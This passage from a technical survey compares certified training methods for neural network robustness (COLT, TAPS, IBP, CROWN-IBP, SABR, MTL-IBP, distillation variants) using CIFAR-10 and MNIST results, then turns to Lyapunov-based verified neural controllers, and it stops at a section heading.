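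The other two terms are regularisers, which are penalties that favour networks with a tighter relaxation. The last term, λ‖θⱼ‖₁, adds up the absolute values of the weights and keeps them small. Rⱼ₊₁ adds up this quantity over the ReLUs of the next layer:

max(0, −l) · max(0, u)

This is the area between the two parallel lines. It is 1 for each ReLU in the toy network, but would be 0.2 if the limits were −0.2 and 1, and zero if the sign were certain. COLT applies the penalty to a layer just before freezing it, because training can no longer tighten that layer's relaxation afterward.

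COLT only estimates the limits l and u during training, using random projections, because the matrices are large. It also trains with a radius 1.05 to 1.5 times the one it needs to certify. The guarantee comes only after training, when a separate, more precise verifier checks the network with the help of mixed-integer programming.

### What COLT gained and what it cost

On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, COLT reached 78.4% accuracy and 60.5% certified accuracy. The best concurrent method, CROWN-IBP, which trains on certified bounds, reached 71.5% and 54.0%. Certified training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, so improving both by about seven percentage points was notable in 2020, though later methods have done better.

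COLT did less well at radius 8/255, where it certified 27.5% of the images and CROWN-IBP certified 30.5%. However, CROWN-IBP used a network with about eight times as many weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

The number of stages grows with the number of layers, and each stage can need its own radius, learning rate and penalty weight. De Palma and colleagues ran the original program for radius 2/255 on a single graphics processor, and it took about 48 hours. Their own faster version took eight and a half hours. After training, Balunovic and Vechev warn, certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days.

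It is also unclear how much of COLT's success comes from latent adversarial examples. De Palma and colleagues propose a simpler method, IBP-R, which trains all the layers at once and never attacks a hidden layer. It runs PGD on real inputs, but within about twice the required radius, and penalises the area of every doubtful ReLU's relaxation, using limits from IBP. They trained both methods on the same networks and checked them with the same branch-and-bound verifier:

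| Radius and method | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, COLT | 78.4% | 61.9% | 8.5 hours |
| 2/255, IBP-R | 78.2% | 62.0% | 2.6 hours |
| 8/255, COLT | 51.9% | 28.7% | 2.9 hours |
| 8/255, IBP-R | 51.4% | 27.9% | 1.6 hours |

(COLT's certified accuracy at 2/255 is higher here than in the original work, probably because the verifier is better.)

De Palma and colleagues tuned IBP-R on the test images and ran COLT with its published settings, which may have favoured IBP-R slightly. Still, IBP-R got almost the same results as COLT by combining attacks on a wider range of real inputs with a penalty on loose relaxations. Running COLT with its penalties but without its latent attacks would show more directly what those attacks contribute.

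### Tolerating a loose relaxation

In *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, Fan and Li (2020) object that a lower loss on latent adversarial examples doesn't necessarily mean better certified robustness. They found that strong latent examples are easy to find when the relaxation is loose, and that removing them doesn't guarantee a tighter relaxation.

In the toy network, training on (1, 1) changed the output layer's response to that impossible point, but IBP's box for the hidden layer still contained it. This was enough for a proof because no ReLUs followed. In a deeper network, the verifier has to propagate the impossible points through more layers, each of which can add more. COLT's penalties address this, but Fan and Li point out that they don't guarantee a tighter relaxation either, and that they need weights chosen by hand.

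Their own method, AdvIBP, minimises two losses together, one from a single-step attack with a random start and the other from IBP's bounds. If the two gradients broadly agree, AdvIBP moves the weights in a direction halfway between them. If they conflict, it gives priority to one loss and removes the part of that loss's gradient that would increase the other. The attack loss has priority while the attack is strong by a chosen measure, and the IBP loss does otherwise. The standard for a strong attack rises during training, so the IBP loss usually has priority later on.

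AdvIBP bases these choices on running averages of earlier gradients to keep random variation between batches of images from biasing them. The share of images that IBP couldn't certify was 9% to 32% lower with this method than with an equally weighted sum of the two losses.

At radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, AdvIBP certified 33.4% of the images, compared with COLT's 27.5%, although its ordinary accuracy was lower (47.1% against 51.7%). At 2/255 it certified only 48.3%, compared with COLT's 60.5%. Fan and Li suspect that minimising the IBP loss restricts the network more than necessary when the radius is small. The verifiers also differed. AdvIBP's results used only IBP, so a more precise verifier might have certified more images.

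Fan and Li also used latent examples, attacking hidden layers one at a time with the earlier layers frozen, as in COLT. This further improved certified robustness. Most of the gain came from the first two layers, and AdvIBP was already competitive when it attacked only the inputs. The combined training was slow, taking about six days on four GPUs for their largest CIFAR-10 network.

### Training the early and late layers together

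*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) identifies a more specific weakness in COLT. When PGD finds a latent adversarial example, the gradient can change the layers after it but not the earlier layers that produced the relaxation, so latent examples don't train those earlier layers for precise bounds. The area penalty does act on each layer before COLT freezes it, which makes the paper's conclusion that COLT never trains the early layers for precise bounds slightly too strong.

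TAPS, a method by Mao and colleagues, divides the network into an early and a late part and trains both at once. IBP computes a box around the values that the early part can produce. PGD then searches this box for points that the late part misclassifies. IBP overestimates the worst loss and PGD underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. Mao and colleagues used a mixed-integer solver to compute the exact worst loss on a small MNIST network, and TAPS came closer to it than the other approximations they tested.

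The hard part is passing a gradient from the point that PGD finds back to the limits of the box. TAPS does this with a rule that Mao and colleagues call a gradient connector. If a coordinate of the point lies a fraction t of the way from its lower limit to its upper limit, the lower limit receives max(0, 1 − 2t) times that coordinate's gradient, and the upper limit receives max(0, 2t − 1) times it. A limit therefore receives the whole gradient when the coordinate is at that limit, and its share falls to zero at the midpoint.

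In the toy network, we can give the hidden units their own weights, so that h₁ = ReLU(w₁x) and h₂ = ReLU(−w₂x). If the weights are positive, the units' upper limits are w₁ and w₂, and the worst latent point is (w₁, w₂). The connector passes the full gradient to both upper limits, so training can reduce the weights. If both weights fall from 1 to 0.7, the box shrinks and the lowest margin in it rises from −0.5 to 0.1. COLT could not make this change after freezing the hidden layer.

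TAPS also runs a separate attack for each wrong class and combines the worst results into one loss. This resembles a verifier's task of proving that no wrong class can overtake the correct one. With a single attack per image and only one ReLU layer in the late part, training collapsed to 31% accuracy on MNIST.

Even when the gradient reaches the early layers, latent examples alone don't produce a provable network. Mao and colleagues therefore multiply the TAPS loss by the ordinary IBP loss. They varied the balance between the two on MNIST at radius 0.3:

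| Training loss | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Average verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP only | 97.6% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 2 seconds |
| TAPS gradient weighted 5 to 1 | 97.9% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 7 seconds |
| TAPS gradient weighted 20 to 1 | 98.8% | 94.3% | 82.7% | 74 seconds |
| TAPS only | 98.5% | 94.5% | 17.5% | 817 seconds |

(For the last two rows, they checked only as many images as the verifier could process in two days.)

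The network trained only on the TAPS loss withstood attack on 94.5% of the images, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 17.5%. This strongly supports Fan and Li's objection. The network may well be robust on many of the unproven images, but proving it takes too long unless training keeps the relaxation tight.

Mao and colleagues also tested a variant called STAPS, which starts from a small box around an adversarial example instead of the full set of permitted inputs. The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy:

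| Dataset and radius | IBP | COLT | TAPS | STAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.8% / 98.0% | 99.2% / 97.1% | 99.2% / 98.4% | 99.2% / 98.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.7% / 93.1% | 97.3% / 85.7% | 97.9% / 93.6% | 98.5% / 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.8% / 52.9% | 78.4% / 60.5% | 75.1% / 61.6% | 79.8% / 63.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.9% / 35.0% | 51.7% / 27.5% | 49.8% / 35.1% | 52.8% / 34.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.9% / 17.9% | not reported | 28.3% / 20.8% | 29.0% / 22.2% |

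At the larger radii, TAPS clearly improves on COLT but is barely better than IBP. At 2/255, TAPS is far better than IBP, but its certified accuracy is only about one percentage point above COLT's original result and slightly below the 61.9% that De Palma and colleagues obtained for COLT with a newer verifier. TAPS also used a deeper network than COLT. STAPS does better than COLT on both measures, even compared with the newer result.

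The best place to divide the network also depends on the radius. At 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 57.5% with one ReLU layer in the late part to 61.6% with five. Only a precise verifier could prove this gain, since the accuracy certified by IBP fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. At 8/255, one ReLU layer was best, and adding others lowered certified accuracy.

Training and certification were still slow when all the layers were trained together. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, TAPS took 39 hours to train and 46 hours to certify. STAPS trained in 13 hours, but certification took more than four and a half days.

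A more thorough search inside the relaxation made little difference. On MNIST at radius 0.3, TAPS reached 93.4% certified accuracy with a single PGD step from one starting point, 93.6% with 20 steps and 93.5% with 100. Wong and colleagues had found something similar for real inputs, where one-step training produced about as much robustness on MNIST as training with 40-step PGD.

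## Training on the verifier's bounds

Adversarial training searches the permitted inputs for a point to train on, and COLT searches inside a relaxation. Certified training skips the search and computes bounds on the network's output over all permitted inputs at once. It then calculates a loss from these bounds and adjusts the weights to lower it.

### The IBP loss and its schedule

For an image and a wrong class i, let Bᵢ be a certified lower bound on the score of the correct class minus the score of class i, valid everywhere within the perturbation radius. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends only on these margins and rises as they shrink. If we put the bounds in place of the margins, the result is at least as high as the loss at any permitted input:

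bound loss = log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−Bᵢ))

With two classes, this is the loss log(1 + e^(−m)) of the toy network, evaluated at IBP's lower limit.

Bounding each margin directly is better than bounding the scores and subtracting. Suppose a hidden value h lies between 0 and 2, and the two scores are h and h − 1. If we bound the scores separately, the first is at least 0 and the second at most 1, so the margin is at least −1. If we subtract first, h cancels and the margin is always 1. IBP training therefore merges the subtraction into the last layer.

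The bounds are computed with multiplications, additions, absolute values and ReLUs, so ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient of the bound loss with respect to the weights. Training is difficult at the start, when the intervals are very wide. A linear layer with 100 inputs and weights of ±0.1 makes every interval ten times as wide, and a ReLU whose input interval is centred on zero only halves that width. After a few layers, the bounds carry almost no information. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2019) reports that training on the IBP loss alone frequently diverges.

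Gowal and colleagues' remedy was to start with a radius of zero, increase it gradually to the target, and mix in the ordinary loss:

κ · loss at x + (1 − κ) · bound loss

In their schedule, κ falls as the radius grows, and training took hundreds of passes through the data. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule by choosing starting weights that make the intervals grow more slowly, and by adding a penalty that controls how many ReLUs are active. Nearly all later methods use both. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), De Palma trains for 160 passes on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, and raises the radius during 80 of them.

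### Tighter bounds from CROWN-IBP and from a second network

Zhang and colleagues' own method, CROWN-IBP, uses a tighter bound where it costs least. IBP first computes limits for all the hidden neurons. CROWN, a verifier that bounds each ReLU between two straight lines, then works backwards from the margins to the input. On the toy network, IBP's limit on the margin is −0.5, while CROWN-IBP's is 0.5, the true minimum. The method trains on a mixture of the two:

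B = (1 − β) · B(IBP) + β · B(CROWN-IBP)

Any such average of two valid lower bounds is also valid. With β = 0.5, the toy margin's bound is 0. Training usually starts with the tighter bound and moves towards IBP as the radius grows.

Using linear relaxations for every layer can make training hundreds of times slower. CROWN-IBP uses them only for the final margins, so its computation grows with the number of classes, though a later refinement removed this dependence. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN-IBP raised certified accuracy over IBP from 91.5% to 93.0% on MNIST at radius 0.3, and from 44.1% to 54.0% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255.

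Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, tried to get good bounds quickly by training a classifier together with a second network that helps compute the bound. The bound allows a larger set of solutions by replacing each layer's equation with a weighted penalty for breaking it. At the values the classifier computes, every equation holds and the penalties are zero, so the maximum over the larger set can't be below the true worst violation, whatever the weights are. Finding the best weights would require a separate optimisation for every image, so the second network predicts them. A poor prediction loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. Dvijotham and colleagues report better certified accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST and on photographs of house numbers, with shorter training, and the first nontrivial certified accuracy they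 knew of on CIFAR-10.

### Why the loosest bounds often train best

Training with IBP, the loosest relaxation in common use, has usually produced better networks than training that relies on linear relaxations throughout. This is surprising because linear relaxations give tighter bounds, which are closer to the worst-case loss that training is meant to reduce.

One reason is that a tighter bound can be harder to optimise. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and an upper limit u. A common version of CROWN bounds the output from below by the line 0 if u is less than 1, and by the line z if u is greater than 1, because this makes the relaxation's area smaller. The lower limit on the output is then 0 when u is 0.99 and −1 when u is 1.01, whereas IBP's lower limit is 0 in both cases. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make CROWN's bound jump, and the gradient on either side does not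 reflect the jump.

In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) cite two earlier studies for this explanation. Lee and colleagues (2021) blamed a non-smooth loss surface, and Jovanović and colleagues (2022) blamed discontinuities and excessive sensitivity. If they are right, smoothing the loss should improve training with tighter bounds, and Balauca and others have tried this. Mao and colleagues still rate IBP's boxes as the most effective relaxation for training.

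IBP's bounds also tighten during training, because the network adapts to them. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with IBP at radius 0.3. IBP then failed to certify 10.7% of the test images, while CROWN, which is normally much tighter, failed on 65.3%. Unlike IBP's boxes, linear relaxations can include negative outputs for a ReLU, as the zonotope in the previous section did. Ranking relaxations by their tightness on ordinary networks is therefore misleading, since the order can reverse during training.

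Zhang and colleagues also suspected that linear relaxations restrict the weights too much. They trained a small MNIST network with Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation, raising the radius from 0 to 0.3 over 60 passes. The second layer's weights stayed about the same size until the radius reached about 0.2, then began to shrink, just as the share of images without a proof began to rise. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and that share hardly rose. The evidence comes from one layer of one network, and smaller weights may be a result of poor optimisation rather than its cause.

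The advantage of loose bounds also depends on the radius. In CTBENCH, CROWN-IBP certified slightly more CIFAR-10 images than IBP at 2/255 (57.1% against 56.0%), but fewer at 8/255 (32.6% against 35.3%). Kaulen and colleagues found the same pattern when they tuned β automatically. The best CROWN-IBP networks kept a large share of the tighter bound until the end of training at 2/255, but that share had to fall almost to zero at 8/255.

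A network has to lose a good deal of flexibility before its IBP intervals become tight. Mao and colleagues measured tightness by dividing the width of the best possible box by the width of IBP's box, using a linear approximation of each network. A ratio near 1 means that IBP is almost exact. At small radii, the methods with the best certified accuracy had the lowest ratios, close to zero, so IBP alone could not show that their networks were robust. At large radii there was no such clear relationship. This suggests using less of the IBP loss when the radius is small and relying more on a precise verifier after training.

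### Combining an attack with a bound

The more recent methods do this by combining the bound loss with an attack. In the formulas below, x_adv is an adversarial input found by PGD or a similar attack.

IBP-R, which matched COLT's results in the previous section by attacking within a larger radius and penalising loose relaxations, minimises

loss at x_adv + (ρ/2) · Σ max(0, −l) · max(0, u)

The sum is over all ReLUs, l and u are the IBP lower and upper bounds on each ReLU's input, and ρ is the penalty's weight. De Palma and colleagues drop the penalty for any image on which the attack succeeds, because the network is not robust there and a tighter relaxation cannot help prove that it is.

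SABR, published by Müller and colleagues in 2023, runs IBP on a small box around the adversarial input instead of on all permitted inputs. It first moves x_adv to the nearest point within (1 − λ)ε of the original image, so that the whole box stays inside the permitted range. It then computes

bound loss over every input within λε of that point

With λ = 1 this is the IBP loss, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes the adversarial loss. Smaller boxes lead to narrower intervals in every later layer, so SABR constrains the weights much less than IBP does.

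MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

α · bound loss + (1 − α) · loss at x_adv

A close relative, CC-IBP, averages the margins before computing the loss:

log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−[α · Bᵢ + (1 − α) · mᵢ(x_adv)]))

Here mᵢ(x_adv) is the actual margin at the adversarial input. SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP each have a single parameter that varies training continuously between pure adversarial training and pure IBP.

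The best settings differ widely between radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma uses α = 0.004 for MTL-IBP and a box with 1% of the full radius for SABR. At 8/255, the values are 0.5 and 70%. Even with an α of 0.004, the bound can have a real influence on training, because the network's bound loss can be far higher than its adversarial loss. But at small radii these methods are closer to adversarial training than to IBP.

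### Losses that are no longer upper bounds

IBP, CROWN-IBP and Dvijotham and colleagues' predictor-verifier training each use a bound loss that is a true upper bound on the worst loss within the radius. The full training loss is an upper bound only when it gives the ordinary loss no weight. The losses of IBP-R, SABR, TAPS, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP are not upper bounds. They can be lower than the true worst loss because they rely on an attack that may miss it.

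A lopsided version of the toy network shows how. Let the margin be 1.5 − h₁ − 2h₂, with x between −1 and 1. The margin is 0.5 at x = 1 and −0.5 at x = −1, so the network fails at x = −1, where the loss reaches its true maximum of 0.97. If PGD starts at x = 0.3, it climbs to x = 1 and stops there, at a loss of 0.47. With λ = 0.1, SABR then bounds the margin for x between 0.8 and 1, where h₂ is zero, and also gets 0.47. IBP's lower bound on the margin over the full range is −1.5, which gives a loss of 1.70. MTL-IBP's weighted average of 0.47 and 1.70 is therefore below the true worst loss whenever α is less than about 0.41.

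So a low SABR or MTL-IBP loss does not prove that the network is robust, even on a training image. Only a verifier that checks the finished network can guarantee that. A network trained with IBP also needs checking, because the bounds computed during training apply only to the training images. One fast IBP pass per test image is usually enough for that network, whereas networks trained with SABR or MTL-IBP need branch and bound.

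The difference is large at small radii. Kaulen and colleagues retrained a SABR network with its published settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and CROWN certified 46.3% of the test images. The published figure for SABR, obtained with a complete verifier, is 62.8%. For IBP, CROWN certified 53.2% in the same test, close to the published 52.9%.

### Certified training compared with PGD

The table compares PGD training with four certified methods on CIFAR-10. All the networks have the same seven-layer convolutional design, which reaches 91.3% accuracy with ordinary training. The PGD row comes from De Palma, who checked the first 500 test images with a limit of 600 seconds per image. The other rows come from Mao and colleagues.

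| Training | Accuracy, 2/255 | Under attack, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 | Under attack, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6% | 57.3% | 57.1% | 48.3% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 65.6% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 36.1% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |

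At 2/255, MTL-IBP's ordinary accuracy is 9 percentage points lower than PGD's and its accuracy under attack is 6 points lower, but the verifier can prove robustness for 64% of the images instead of about 1%. At 8/255, ordinary accuracy is 24 points lower, and the verifier can prove robustness for only 35% of the images.

At 2/255, strong attacks failed on 73% of the images. Certified accuracy after PGD training was very low because the verifier mostly ran out of time, not because the networks are fragile. Proofs are sometimes possible after PGD training. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, De Palma's PGD-trained network reached 17.4% certified accuracy at 1/255, probably helped by the smaller radius and a heavier penalty on large weights. For the same dataset and radius, Mao and colleagues report certified accuracy of about zero after PGD training, but they tried only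 ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

Mao and colleagues also found that certified training at large radii could match or beat PGD training in accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SABR reached 36.1% and their PGD network reached 35.9%. But their PGD network seems weak, because De Palma's reached 41.6% with the same design. A stronger form of adversarial training in Mao and colleagues' benchmark reached 42.5%.

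SortNet, an architecture whose outputs can never change by more than its inputs do, holds the record at 8/255, ahead of all these methods. It certifies 40.4% of the images and has an accuracy of 54.8%. At 2/255 it certifies only 56.9%, well below SABR and MTL-IBP.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Each row of the table describes one network, but every certified method can produce many. In MTL-IBP, for example, raising α usually lowers ordinary accuracy and, up to a point, raises certified accuracy. A new method can therefore look better than older ones just because a researcher tuned it more carefully or chose a different trade-off between the two accuracies.

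Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared whole curves. For each method, an automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings, including the learning rate, the schedule, the training radius and the balance between losses. It kept the combinations for which no other was better in both ordinary and certified accuracy. Fast incomplete verifiers guided the search, and a complete verifier checked a selection of the final networks. The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the published result next to the listed retuned network that had the highest certified accuracy:

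| Method | Published, 2/255 | Retuned, 2/255 | Published, 8/255 | Retuned, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.8% / 52.9% | 69.2% / 56.0% | 48.9% / 35.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.5% / 54.0% | 76.3% / 60.9% | 46.3% / 33.4% | 52.5% / 34.4% |
| SABR | 79.2% / 62.8% | 80.2% / 64.4% | 52.4% / 35.1% | 54.9% / 35.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1% / 63.2% | 79.9% / 64.5% | 53.4% / 35.4% | 54.2% / 35.3% |

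In the published results at 2/255, MTL-IBP is 9 points ahead of CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy. After retuning, the lead is less than 4 points. Part of CROWN-IBP's improvement came from restoring the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the bound loss, which later work had dropped as unnecessary. At 8/255, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP have nearly equal certified accuracy, and the newer methods are ahead only in ordinary accuracy, by 3 or 4 points.

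Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has been marginal since IBP training began. At small radii, the newer methods are clearly better. On TinyImageNet, for example, MTL-IBP's published lead over IBP in certified accuracy was 8.2 points, and it grew to 9.1 after retuning.

No method was best everywhere. At 2/255, SABR generally gave the highest ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy, by a small margin. At 8/255, all four methods contributed networks to the combined curve. The methods may also certify largely the same images. Mao and colleagues trained six MNIST networks at radius 0.3, each with a different certified method. Of the 10,000 test images, 9,180 were certified for all six networks and 452 for none. If the failures had been independent, the expected counts would have been about 6,816 and 0. Some images seem to be hard for every current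 method.

All these accuracies are probably somewhat too high, since researchers in this field usually tune their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues also did this to keep their results comparable, but they repeated the tuning for CIFAR-10 on a fifth of the training images, set aside for that purpose. The curves were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255, though having fewer images to train on could explain part of the drop.

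### Learning from an adversarially trained network

PGD-trained networks are more accurate than certified ones but hard to prove robust. Two methods from 2026 try to transfer some of that accuracy through distillation, training one network (the student) to imitate a PGD-trained network (the teacher).

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the two networks just before their last layer. The values there are the network's features. The student minimises the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for the distance between its features and the teacher's:

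β · Σⱼ max[(lowⱼ − tⱼ)², (highⱼ − tⱼ)²]

This β is unrelated to the one in CROWN-IBP. tⱼ is the teacher's feature on the original image. To get lowⱼ and highⱼ, the method mixes the student's feature at x_adv with IBP's lower and upper limits on it, respectively, using the same α as in CC-IBP. The penalty therefore keeps the student's features close to the teacher's across a range of values, not just at one input.

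De Palma trained each CIFAR-10 network six times, with and without the teacher. At 2/255, the teacher raised average accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, accuracy rose by one point, while the change in certified accuracy was within the variation between runs. The gains were larger on TinyImageNet, where accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.9% and certified accuracy from 26.5% to 27.6%. The CIFAR-10 teachers were themselves almost impossible to certify, as the PGD row in the earlier table shows, so the student is provable because of the CC-IBP loss. A teacher without adversarial training worked less well.

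Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, keep the teacher out of the bounds. Their method, AD-CERT, replaces the adversarial half of MTL-IBP:

α · bound loss + (1 − α) · KL(teacher's probabilities at x, student's probabilities at x_adv)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The student learns to give the teacher's answer for the original image even when the student's input has been attacked. An ordinary label sets the target probability of the correct class to 1, so the adversarial loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. With a teacher's probabilities, the margin's target is finite. For example, if the teacher gives the correct class 90% and another class 5%, the ideal margin between them is log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. A finite target may suit certified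 training well, because larger margins tend to need larger weights, which widen IBP's intervals.

AD-CERT certified 65.1% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, with 79.2% accuracy, and 35.8% at 8/255, with 53.7% accuracy. Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist in their own software with their AD-CERT settings. At 2/255 it certified only 59.8%, nearly 5 points less than De Palma had reported. They concede that further tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might narrow the gap. Since De Palma's figure is an average over six runs with little variation, the rerun is better evidence that CC-Dist is sensitive to its settings than that it is a weak method. At 2/255, AD-CERT's best result certifies about half a point more than CC-Dist's, while CC-Dist's is more than two points more accurate, and a single setting can produce this kind of difference.

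It isn't clear that a teacher helps more than careful tuning does. One of Kaulen and colleagues' retuned SABR networks, which had no teacher, reached 82.0% accuracy and 64.1% certified accuracy at 2/255, almost the same as CC-Dist. On TinyImageNet, another reached 40.6% and 28.9%, slightly better than AD-CERT's 40.1% and 28.2%. Nobody has run the same broad search on the teacher-based methods, which might also improve with it.

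### Does PGD training certify better on CIFAR-10?

One recent result contradicts all of these comparisons. Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, conclude that IBP training gives better certification on MNIST but fails on CIFAR-10, where PGD training does far better. These are the shares of 512 CIFAR-10 test images that they report as verified at each radius:

| Training | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
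|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 55% | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| IBP, trained at 2/255 | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| PGD, trained at 8/255 | 94% | 90% | 80% | 67% | 58% |

The radii in the table range from about a quarter of 1/255 to 0.008, which is about 2/255. The PGD network therefore trained at about four times the largest radius tested, while the IBP network trained at roughly that radius. Training at a larger radius than the one being checked is a known way to raise certified accuracy, so a fair comparison would have used the same training radius for both methods.

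The networks are also unusual in being small and recursive, with no convolutions and roughly 191,000 weights. PGD training may well leave such a small network easier to verify than the seven-layer networks in the other studies.

The IBP network did no better than the ordinary one at any radius, which suggests that its training had no useful effect. Deshmukh and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of input values in CIFAR-10, which they say makes the intervals too wide. But IBP certified 56% of the images at 2/255 in CTBENCH with the same number of inputs, so a poor schedule or an unsuitable architecture is a more likely cause.

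The verified shares also appear not to be certified accuracies in the usual sense. Certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because misclassified images don't count towards it. Deshmukh and colleagues don't report ordinary accuracy, but a certified accuracy of 94% would be above the 91.3% ordinary accuracy that the much more suitable convolutional network reaches with ordinary training. In their MNIST results, the share verified for the IBP network rises from 18% at radius 0.01 to 78% at 0.08, although any image that is robust at the larger radius must also be robust at the smaller one. Drawing a new random sample of 512 images for each radius could shift the result by a few points, but not by 60.

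## Training controllers to satisfy a property over a whole region

A controller reads the state of a machine, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and chooses an action, such as a torque. The state often consists of only a few numbers, each within a known range, so a verifier can divide the whole range into boxes and check every box. Training can cover the same boxes, so it leaves out no state in the range. Checking the whole input range this way would be infeasible for an image classifier with hundreds of pixels. Its proofs instead cover small regions around particular images, so they don't apply to the next photograph it receives.

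It also helps to know the machine's dynamics, the equations that give the next state from the current state and action. A specification can then describe what the machine does, not just what the network outputs. Nobody has to label the counterexamples, because the equations determine whether a state violates the specification.

### An energy that falls at every step

The property that researchers most often want from a controller is stability, which means that the machine settles at a chosen equilibrium, such as a pendulum standing upright. Checking this directly would mean following infinitely many trajectories for an unlimited time. Aleksandr Lyapunov's method, from 1892, needs only a condition on a single step. It uses a function V, similar to an energy, that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step:

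V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(state)

Here κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so it shrinks towards zero and the state approaches the equilibrium.

The condition often can't hold everywhere, for example because a motor's torque is limited. Researchers therefore choose a box B around the equilibrium and a threshold ρ, and consider only the states in B where V is below ρ. From each of these states, V must fall as required and the next state must still be in B. The next state is then in the same set, so the same conditions apply to it. The full set of states from which the machine settles is its region of attraction, and the proof certifies part of it.

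*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a point that moves a tenth of the way to the origin at each step. V is the squared distance from the origin, and B is the square from −1 to 1 on each axis. V falls by 19% per step and the point never leaves the square, so the whole square, with an area of 4, is a valid region. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout B, then certified only the largest level set of V that fitted inside it, which here is a circle with an area of 3.14. In harder problems, that requirement also forces training to reduce V at states the final guarantee won't cover. Yang and colleagues drop the requirement wherever V is at least ρ.

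The controller is a neural network, and V can be one too. Yang and colleagues construct V so that it is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere whatever the weights are, which leaves only the conditions on the next state to prove. A network can satisfy these conditions trivially by making V larger than ρ almost everywhere, which shrinks the certified region to almost nothing. Training therefore needs an extra term that favours a large region, and a fair comparison of methods has to include the region's size.

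### Searching for states that violate the condition

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained the controller and V together in a counterexample-guided loop. They worked in continuous time, where the rate of change of V has to be negative. With the equilibrium at zero, their loss is

average over sampled states x of [ max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, rate of change of V at x) ] + V(0)²

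After training, dReal, an SMT solver that can handle functions such as sines, searches for a state where V is not positive or not falling. The search leaves out a tiny ball around the equilibrium, where V and its rate of change are so close to zero that numerical errors could decide the result. The solver either proves that no violation exists outside the ball or returns a state that violates the conditions to within a small tolerance. Chang and colleagues add that state to the training samples and train again. Because of the tolerance, the state may not be a real counterexample, but adding it does no harm, because it has no label that could be wrong and its loss is zero if it satisfies the conditions.

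Training rarely found a good controller from random starting weights. Chang and colleagues therefore started from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear controller designed for a linear approximation of the dynamics near the equilibrium. On problems such as landing a drone and balancing a jointed robot, their method certified much larger regions than LQR or polynomial methods. However, their controllers were almost always linear, and the neural network represented the Lyapunov function V.

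SMT solvers struggle when the formulas for the controller, the dynamics and V become complicated, but they remain useful on small systems. For example, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal to certify a neural controller for a system with three state variables, where the task is to hold an iron ball at a set height. Other researchers have searched for counterexamples with mixed-integer programming, which handles neural controllers and larger systems better but requires a piecewise-linear approximation of the dynamics.

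Yang and colleagues used PGD to find violating states during training and ran a verifier only afterwards. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, is based on Beta-CROWN and splits boxes of states in this work. A bisection search over ρ finds the largest region over which the verifier can prove the property.

With this method, Yang and colleagues reported the first formal guarantees for neural controllers with output feedback, where the controller receives sensor readings instead of the full state. A second network estimates the state from the readings. The proof has to cover every state and every possible estimation error, which doubles the number of inputs.

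PGD made training fast, but verification remained hard. For the largest system, a quadrotor drone modelled in two dimensions, training an output-feedback controller took 7.5 minutes and verifying it took 8.9 hours.

### Why counterexamples may not be enough

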